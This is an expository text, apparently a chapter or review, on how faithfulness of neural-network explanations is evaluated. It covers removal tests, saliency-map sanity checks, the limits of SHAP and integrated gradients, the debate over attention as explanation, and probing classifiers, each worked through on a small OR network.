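Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 papers that proposed a way to evaluate explanations without human participants, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Of these groups, 18 directly test faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, and 12 concern plausibility. The review also classifies tests by how much they interfere with the model or its data:

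| Level | What the test involves | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| I | Only the explanation and the input | 13 |
| II | The model's outputs or activations as well | 13 |
| III | Changing the input | 7 |
| IV | Changing the model, for example by retraining it or randomising its weights | 6 |
| V | Specially prepared data or models | 2 |

Only levels I to III evaluate a particular explanation where someone is using it. Levels IV and V evaluate the method that produced it, so the judge could learn something about the method in general from a good result there, but nothing about this defendant.

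Tests also rest on assumptions that often go unstated. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. But a network with hidden units ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2 − x1), whose sum is the output, gives the same four outputs as the small network and computes them differently, so a faithful account of its hidden units should be different. Another assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently. This is false for OR, because what x1 adds depends on whether x2 is 1.

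### Removing part of the input

If an explanation highlights part of an input, an obvious test is to remove that part and see what happens. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores of this sort for text in 2020, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare them with other tests. Let r be the highlighted part and f the model's score for the class it originally predicted. Then:

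comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that removing r weakens the prediction, and a low sufficiency score means that r alone is enough to keep it.

On the small network, let 0 stand for a removed input, and take r = {x1} at (1, 1). Removing x1 gives (0, 1), where the output is still 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0. Keeping only x1 gives (1, 0), where the output is also 1, so sufficiency is 0 as well. In other words, x1 is enough for the output but not needed. Changing the output weights to 0 and 1 turns the network into AND ("both inputs are 1"), and the result for x1 is reversed:

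| Network at (1, 1) | r | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | {x1} | 0 | 0 |
| OR | {x1, x2} | 1 | 0 |
| AND | {x1} | 1 | 1 |
| AND | {x1, x2} | 1 | 0 |

Whether {x1} is a faithful explanation of the OR network depends on what the highlight means. It passes the test if it means that x1 was enough to produce the output, but fails if it means that the output depended on x1. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a highlight alone doesn't show which meaning is intended, and that this ambiguity is a major reason tests of faithfulness disagree.

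The table also shows that highlighting everything gets the best score on both tests, for both OR and AND. Comparisons therefore need highlights of a fixed size, and DeYoung and colleagues averaged scores over highlights of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Bad explanations can score well on other tests too. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map that beat leading methods on existing tests.

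Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations that rank different pairs of features highest. One of the tests, infidelity, here measures the average squared error when an explanation's scores are used to predict the four drops.

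| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first on each test. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone changes the score little, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each largely makes up for the loss of the other. The two inputs of the OR network also make up for each other at (1, 1).

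Shanklin and colleagues want people to choose a test that fits the explanation's purpose. US lenders who refuse credit, for example, must state their principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. A method like SHAP splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet removing either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than removing either of the named ones. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the applicant won't learn from the notice that it is worth checking.

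### Unfamiliar inputs and retrained models

Removing parts of an input can produce one unlike anything in the training data, such as a sentence with half its words missing. If the output changes, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar form of the input. Suppose the training data for the small network had contained only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The OR and AND networks would fit these data equally well, so the result of testing x1 would depend entirely on how the network handles (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

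One response is to choose carefully what replaces the missing part. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) worked with models that process documents such as forms and receipts. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the input at random with various fillers, such as a mask symbol for a word, and kept the fillers that reduced performance least. They reason that every filler removes information, so a larger drop probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But a filler that leaves some of the information would also cause a smaller drop, so this rule could favour fillers that remove less information.

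Another response is to retrain the model after removing features, as in ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, so test inputs with gaps now resemble its training data. If it still predicts well, the removed features seem not to have mattered.

The objection to retraining a network after removing a feature is that it tests a different model. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data and a network uses only x1. After x1 is removed, a retrained network can use x2 and do just as well. The result suggests that x1 was unimportant, although the original network depended on nothing else. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that redundant features can mask the effect of removal and that retraining can alter a model in uncontrolled ways. Retraining is better suited to testing the data than the original network,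 because it can show whether the remaining data contain enough information for the task.

Removing x1 from the original network would have exposed the dependence immediately, but only by testing the network on (0, 1), an input that never occurred in training. The only alternative in this example is to test a different network.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid the dispute over removal by testing methods on cases where they already know the right explanation. DFKI, the German research centre behind the VXAI review, describes several ways to create such cases in its online catalogue of tests. Researchers can build images from simple shapes and make the label depend on only some of them, or calculate the labels in a table from a few chosen columns. They can also insert a trigger into an input, such as a small mark that changes the model's prediction, and check whether a heat map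 highlights the mark.

The review counts 119 papers that propose some form of comparing explanations with a reference answer. Many of them use human annotations as the reference, so they measure plausibility. Even with synthetic data, the comparison assumes that an accurate model uses the intended feature. If every circle in the data is also red, a network can identify circles accurately by colour alone. The DFKI catalogue says that a synthetic dataset should ideally permit only one valid explanation, but that this is not always the case in practice. It also cites a recommendation to test only on inputs where the model is correct and confident.

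Synthetic data can determine which inputs matter, but not how the hidden units combine them. The two OR networks above would both learn the same four examples perfectly. Testing a claim about the inside of a network requires a network built to run a known algorithm, such as the small OR network. A method that identified h2, rather than h1, as the unit that counts the inputs would be wrong, and the error could not be blamed on unfamiliar inputs.

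Failure on a planted case is strong evidence against a method, at least for cases of that kind. Success is harder to generalise, because it shows only that the method can find a cause of the planted kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heat-map method highlights a certain mark in 90 of 100 networks that use the mark and in 30 of 100 that don't. The likelihood ratio is 3, as in the wolf example, but it applies to an ordinary network only if the method has similar error rates there. Those rates may differ because an inserted trigger is usually a single, decisive cue, whereas an ordinary classifier may combine many overlapping ones. A trained network also may not divide its work among units as neatly as a hand-built one.

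### Do the tests agree?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts older work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness tests correlate only weakly with each other. The method that ranks highest on one test often ranks lowest on another.

Results for document models are better. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods using 17 tests, and several faithfulness tests, including sufficiency, ranked the methods similarly. Two other tests were useless in this setting. Monotonicity has only two possible values and was usually 0, because slight noise is enough to fail it. Infidelity, in the form they used, was almost identical for nearly all methods. The most faithful method overall was occlusion, which scores part of an input by covering it and measuring how the output changes.

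This agreement may result partly from how the tests were designed. The removal tests used the same fillers as the explanation methods, and occlusion also works by removal. If a model reacts oddly to a filler, that could improve occlusion's score on several tests at once. Schuster and Boge similarly point out that explanation methods can all agree and still be wrong.

Tests of explanations in words agree less. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations from four language models on a set of commonsense questions. The tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 36% to 54% depending on the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 between its own test of written reasoning and earlier tests, and interprets this as a sign that the tests measure different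 things. That may be right, because tests of different claims can disagree without either being wrong, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do about x1. But the correlations would also be low if one of the tests were mostly noise.

Cases with known answers can help separate these possibilities. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, then measures how often a test scores the faithful one higher. For example, if a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because she is a singer, an explanation that cites her album sales should score lower than one that cites her profession. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites an evaluation of this type in which prominent tests often failed to beat random baselines. In its own data, a test that removes steps from written reasoning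 scored 0.35 at separating faithful from unfaithful reasoning, where chance is 0.5. However, this result relies on human labels of faithfulness, and people may not be able to judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

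## Scores for the importance of inputs

Methods for scoring inputs, like faithfulness tests, can disagree because they test different claims. An attribution is a score for how much an input contributed to an output, but "contributed" can mean several things. For the small OR network at (1, 1), three common methods give x1 the scores 0, 0 and 0.5, and all three scores are correct.

### Three scores for the same input

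The *gradient* shows whether a tiny change in x1 would change the output. It is 0 at (1, 1) because such a change moves h1 and h2 equally and y is their difference.

*Removal* measures how much the output changes when x1 is set to 0 and x2 stays at 1. As in the comprehensiveness test, the score is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applying it to a network requires a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, which here is (0, 0). The SHAP score of 0.5 worked out earlier is a Shapley value. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if x1 changes before x2 and 0 if it changes after, and the score is the average of the two. It is x1's share of the difference between the output at (1, 1) and the output at the baseline.

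Changing the output weights turns the same network into AND or XOR, and the three scores for x1 then change in different ways:

| Network at (1, 1) | Output | Gradient | Removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

When x1 and x2 are both 1, the Shapley value of x1 is the same for OR and AND, although removing x1 changes the output only for AND. For XOR the value is 0, although removing x1 would change the output from 0 to 1. This is because the Shapley value averages over the order in which inputs are added, and adding x1 first raises the output by 1 while adding it second lowers the output by 1.

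The Shapley value also depends on the baseline. With (0, 1) as the baseline for OR, x1 adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0. Averaging over all four binary inputs as baselines gives 0.125, because only (0, 0) gives x1 a nonzero value.

### From gradients to heat maps

For an image classifier, the gradient of a class score contains one number per pixel (or three, for a colour image). Displayed as a picture, these numbers form a saliency map, a kind of heat map. Gradients take little computation but have a well-known weakness. As the OR network shows, the gradient is 0 once the output has levelled off, even for inputs that raised it to that level.

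Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IGj = (xj − bj) × (average of ∂f/∂xj along the line from b to x)

The OR network's slope for x1 is 1 over the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 over the second half, so the average slope and the score are both 0.5. Other variants alter the gradient to make clearer pictures. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation sets negative values to 0 at each ReLU during the backward pass.

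Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, in which small filters slide across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations recording where it responded. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score over its grid, adds them up and sets negative totals to 0. Suppose one filter has an activation of 4 in the top left corner and an average gradient of 0.5, while another has an activation of 2 in the bottom right corner and an average gradient of −1. The totals are 2 and −2, so Grad-CAM highlights only the top left corner. The bottom right corner lowered the class score, but it gets a 0, the same as a region that had no effect.

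SHAP estimates Shapley values. Calculating them exactly for p inputs involves 2^p combinations of present and absent inputs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and too many to compute for the pixels of an image. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) sampled 500 combinations and 100 baselines for tabular data, and for images they used a version of SHAP that blocks out groups of pixels.

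All of these numbers are evidence in the sense of data taken from the model. Readers usually interpret them as showing that the model relied on the highlighted inputs, but the calculations don't guarantee this.

### Maps that stayed the same when the network changed

If a map shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers in steps, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights were left, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

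Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization, although the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original signs.

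The unchanged maps count against guided backpropagation because they would look much the same whether or not the network had learned anything. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so by the law of likelihood such a map doesn't support a claim about what the network learned. The method also wouldn't help a developer find an error in the weights.

The small network shows how this can happen. At (1, 1), the OR network passes 1 back to h1 and −1 back to h2. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with 0, so x1 gets a score of 1. It also replaces the XOR network's −2 for h2 with 0, which gives x1 the same score. The AND network passes 0 back to h1 and 1 back to h2, so x1 gets 1 there too. At this input, the method can't distinguish between the three networks, though they compute different functions.

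*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a more general reason. It proves that, under certain conditions, the product of a long chain of matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns any vector into a multiple of one fixed pattern. If a method's backward pass amounts to such a product, the pattern on the map no longer depends on the class score the calculation started from or on the weights near the output.

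In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation. Some saliency maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

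### Disputes about the randomisation test

Part of the dispute was about how to compare two maps. A workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues had reported that integrated gradients barely changed under randomisation. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to that paper, attributed this result to two choices. The analysis had ignored the signs of the scores, and it had included black pixels, which always score 0 when the baseline is a black image. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, so the maps for any two networks would appear similar. Without the black pixels, the rank correlation between the maps fell to about 0.4, and with the signs kept it fell to 0.

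The remaining 0.4 arises because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, so part of the image survives in the map even when the gradients are random. Sundararajan and Taly got an average correlation of 0.424 by multiplying images by random numbers. They added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy. A few months later, Adebayo and colleagues gave results both with and without signs in their full paper, but maintained that people who look at the pictures could still be misled.

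Later results vary with the model and the measure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), removal-based scores passed reliably, while integrated gradients for a network trained on wine data kept a correlation of around 0.5 after complete randomisation.

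Another objection is that the images may explain the result. A digit is the only thing in its picture, so an untrained network may respond to it too. A map that highlights the digit may then be right for both the trained and the untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the test. The plain gradient also passed.

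Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can tell good methods from bad ones. Their result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to learning, but the maps that failed the test still aren't evidence of what a network learned. If an untrained network gives the same map of a bird as a trained one, the map can't show what training taught the network about birds, whether the method or the photograph caused the match.

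Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They prove that, on a common measure of image similarity, maps of pure noise score close to the best possible, because two noise maps have nothing in common. A noisy method can therefore score better than a faithful one. When they blurred parts of images and measured how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, whereas the randomisation test ranked them the other way round.

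Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when some of the network's layers are randomised. A network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ ignores an input, f ignores it too, whatever weights g has. When they randomised the upper layers of one classifier, a lake and some grass stayed unimportant in the maps, as they should have. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may leave much of the output intact.

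This argument is convincing for maps made halfway through the randomisation, but less so against the result for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. The test still seems useful as a minimum requirement, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method that passes may be uninformative.

Maps can also change when the network and its prediction don't. The OR network outputs 0.999 at (0.5, 0.499) and 1 at (0.5, 0.501), but the gradient for each input is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second. Attackers can exploit this instability by altering an image slightly so that its map changes while the predicted class stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite two research groups that manipulated saliency maps on purpose. Someone who wants to hide what a classifier relies on could do the same, so a map from an untrusted source deserves extra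 suspicion.

### A limit on SHAP and integrated gradients

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' measured survival. The XOR network shows that this inference can fail, since x1 has a Shapley value of 0 and still changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general for methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

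- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's score depends only on its own function.

The difficulty arises even in a model with a single input. Completeness fixes that input's score at f(x) − f(b), which depends only on the model's outputs at two points. Let b = 0 and x = 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at an input of 0.5 and then falls to 1. The input gets a score of 1 in both models. But if both trends continue past x = 1, someone who wanted a higher output should increase the input to the first model and decrease the input to the second.

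The theorem concerns any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of recognising a falling model, and specificity its lowest probability of recognising a rising one. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule recognises every falling model with a probability of at least 0.9, it will wrongly call some rising model falling with a probability of at least 0.9. Ignoring the model and guessing "falling" 90% of the time would do just as well. The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near x but have identical scores. The OR and AND networks are one such pair. With (0, 0) as the baseline, they have identical scores at (1, 1), but a small change in x1 there matters in only one of them.

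The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around x and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and SHAP works for them.

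The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied simple curves of the form ax^n − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the actual changes in output with what the scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is less worrying for ordinary heat maps because the experiment treated single pixels as inputs, while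 people usually ask about whole regions.

Several things remain possible. Gradients answer questions about sufficiently small changes correctly, and extra knowledge about a model may rule out the awkward pairs. For larger changes, one can simply query the model. Suppose its output can't change faster than L times the change in one input, and someone wants to know whether moving this input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. With n random queries, the method of Bilodeau and colleagues never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

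1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The number of queries needed grows quickly if several inputs vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten inputs. A Shapley value still divides up the output as its definition requires, so the scores are not wrong, but the theorem shows that people can't generally use that division to predict what changing an input would do.

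### Does attention explain predictions?

Attention weights look like importance scores that require no extra computation. In the late 2010s, researchers often displayed them as heat maps over text. A dispute about this practice began in 2019, mostly over recurrent networks that classified text. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word, which may also contain information about the other words. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the output layer classifies the result.

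Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if large attention weights mark the words responsible for a prediction, attention should rank words similarly to other measures of importance. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets of reviews, news, medical records and questions, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. For a simpler model that didn't mix information between words, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

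They also shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times, leaving everything else unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had originally received a very large weight. In one film review, attention highlighted the word "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed this probability by a median of only 0.006.

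Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. They measured the difference between sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most about 0.69. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum. One exception was texts about patients whom a model classified as diabetic. In these, a few telling words seem to have mattered, and changing the weights did change the output.

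Such results are less surprising given that attention takes a weighted average of the words' vectors. Suppose three words have one-number vectors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 0.93, and reversing the weights gives 1.07. If the recurrent network has already spread the same information over all the words, changing which word gets the most attention has little effect on the average.

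Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that a weight shows the importance of the vector it multiplies, whatever that vector represents. They set weights to 0, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. One model classified online questions by topic using attention over sentences. In 8.7% of cases, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases. This favours attention, but in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the decision.

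Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the gradient for each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order changed the decision after fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and sometimes a poor one.

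### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but not their experiments with altered attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had substituted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

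In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all. They fixed all attention weights to be equal, retrained the models and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On one set of news articles the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so adversarial weights there prove little. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the weights vary by chance. On some of the diabetes records they varied a lot, which makes the adversarial weights there less impressive.

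Next they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. This worked to some extent. On film reviews, a network whose attention weights diverged from the originals by 0.405 on average kept an F1 score of 0.906. The weights were easy to manipulate on most datasets, though less easy than the search on individual texts had suggested.

To test whether the alternative weights were equally good, they gave them to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation and must combine the words using the weights supplied. These are its F1 scores:

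| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped another model on all four datasets, while the adversarial ones did much worse on three. Attention had therefore learned something about which words are informative. This is evidence that the weights are useful to that other model, but the original network could still have based a particular prediction on information that its recurrent layers had moved elsewhere.

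*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticised the trained adversary too, arguing that making it copy the original model's predictions, including mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention and so severely limits the search. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same procedure on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the procedure failed to produce different attention. It is unclear whether attention is more faithful on those tasks or the procedure is just weaker there.

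### One set of numbers, several claims

Nobody in this dispute doubted that the attention weights were accurate data from the network. Jain and Wallace conceded that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist. They disagreed about whether a word's attention weight equals its importance to the prediction. In the terms of Rizzo and colleagues, they agreed on the evidence e but disputed its interpretation g.

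An attention weight is the share that one position's vector receives in an average. It measures the importance of the word at that position only if the vector mainly represents that word and the output depends on how much of the vector enters the average. Mixing information between words undermines the first condition, which fits the better results for models without mixing. The second condition fails for any prediction that stays the same when the weights are shuffled.

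Changing a network's design can make both claims more accurate. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) altered recurrent networks to make the vectors at different positions less alike. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the outputs significantly, and removing items in order of attention changed decisions sooner. Whether an interpretation is reasonable can therefore depend on the network.

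### Large language models

Most of the 2019 results come from classifiers that are far smaller than current language models and have only one or two attention layers. A transformer has many such layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies the same question in models that generate text, including GPT-2 and two small Llama models. It first verifies that an intervention moved attention, by 16% to 24% of the total, and only then tests whether the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction.

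Language models often give a large share of attention to the first token (a word or word piece) of a text, whatever it is, but *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that this token contributes very little to the attention layer's output. This is because a token's contribution depends on the vector that its attention weight multiplies, as well as on the weight. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. The vector's direction also matters, because vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. The paper proposes a score that accounts for the weight and for the vector's length and direction. In interventions on several models, this score identified critical tokens better than scores based on attention alone.

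Gradients don't always do better than attention. *ICE* (2026) compared the faithfulness of the two across seven language models and six languages. For one model in French, gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6%. For another model in German, attention scored slightly higher, at 82.7% against 80.4%. The scores also depended on how the test altered the text, so they aren't fixed properties of the methods.

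Some recent methods combine the two kinds of evidence. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) multiplies information from gradients and attention together for each new token, then aggregates the scores over the whole answer. It also compares methods while keeping the same expected share of the text, since otherwise a method could look better because its test removed less. Even with this control, some methods find a few words that are enough for the output, some find a broad set whose removal damages it, and some spread their scores so widely that they single out nothing.

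When a model writes out several steps before answering, a prompt word may affect the answer only through an earlier step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this indirect influence. In removal tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with two sets of questions, its scores did better than scores for direct influence alone in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11%. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says the 2019 dispute helped motivate researchers to move from displaying attention to disabling individual attention heads and observing what the model can no longer do.

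## Information that is present and information that is used

The vector that a network computes for a word can hold information from the whole text, which is one reason attention weights are a poor guide to the importance of words. Researchers can also study these vectors directly to find out what information they hold. A property of the input is *decodable* from a layer if someone can work it out from that layer's activations. The network *uses* the information if its output depends on it. Information can be decodable but unused, as in the small OR network.

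Its output is h1 − h2. An analyst could instead compute h1 − 2h2 from the same two hidden units:

| Input | (h1, h2) | h1 − 2h2 | Output, h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The quantity h1 − 2h2 is the output of the textbook's XOR network, so an analyst can always use the hidden state to tell whether exactly one input is 1. The output layer of the network studied here discards this distinction. The input (1, 1) produces the hidden state (2, 1), and shifting that state to (1, 0) changes h1 − 2h2 from 0 to 1, but the output remains 1. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the state (1, 0), so the shift doesn't put the network in an unfamiliar state.

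A single shift can also mislead. Moving the hidden state from (1, 0) to (0, 0) lowers both the XOR reading and the output from 1 to 0, so someone who tried only this shift might conclude that the output follows XOR. The difference h1 − h2 predicts the result of both shifts, while the XOR reading predicts only one.

### Training and scoring a probe

A probe automates the search for formulas like h1 − 2h2. The researcher runs the network, with its weights fixed, on examples labelled with some property, such as the part of speech of each word, and records the activations of one layer. The researcher then trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations. The probe's score is usually its accuracy on new examples, which the researcher compares with the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Barez and colleagues date the peak of this work to 2016–2019,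 when it produced a long list of the kinds of information present in language models.

The simplest probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum of the activations for each label and choose the label with the highest sum. Other probes are small neural networks with hidden layers, which can find information in more complicated forms but can also compute the label themselves. For example, no linear probe can compute XOR from the raw inputs x1 and x2, but a probe with two ReLU units can learn to do so just as the textbook's network does, and its perfect accuracy would reflect what the probe had learned.

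### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

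They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags and nearly 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well. In a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of this type scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random version.

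Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have an advantage because word identities are easier to read there.

The same check weakens the XOR example. Suppose someone labels the four inputs of the OR network 0 or 1 at random. A linear probe can fit any labels for the three hidden states, so it makes a mistake only when (0, 1) and (1, 0), which share a state, get different labels. Its average accuracy over random labellings is 87.5%, compared with 100% for XOR. The probe can fit half of the 16 possible labellings perfectly, so its success on XOR is only weak evidence that the network has anything to do with XOR.

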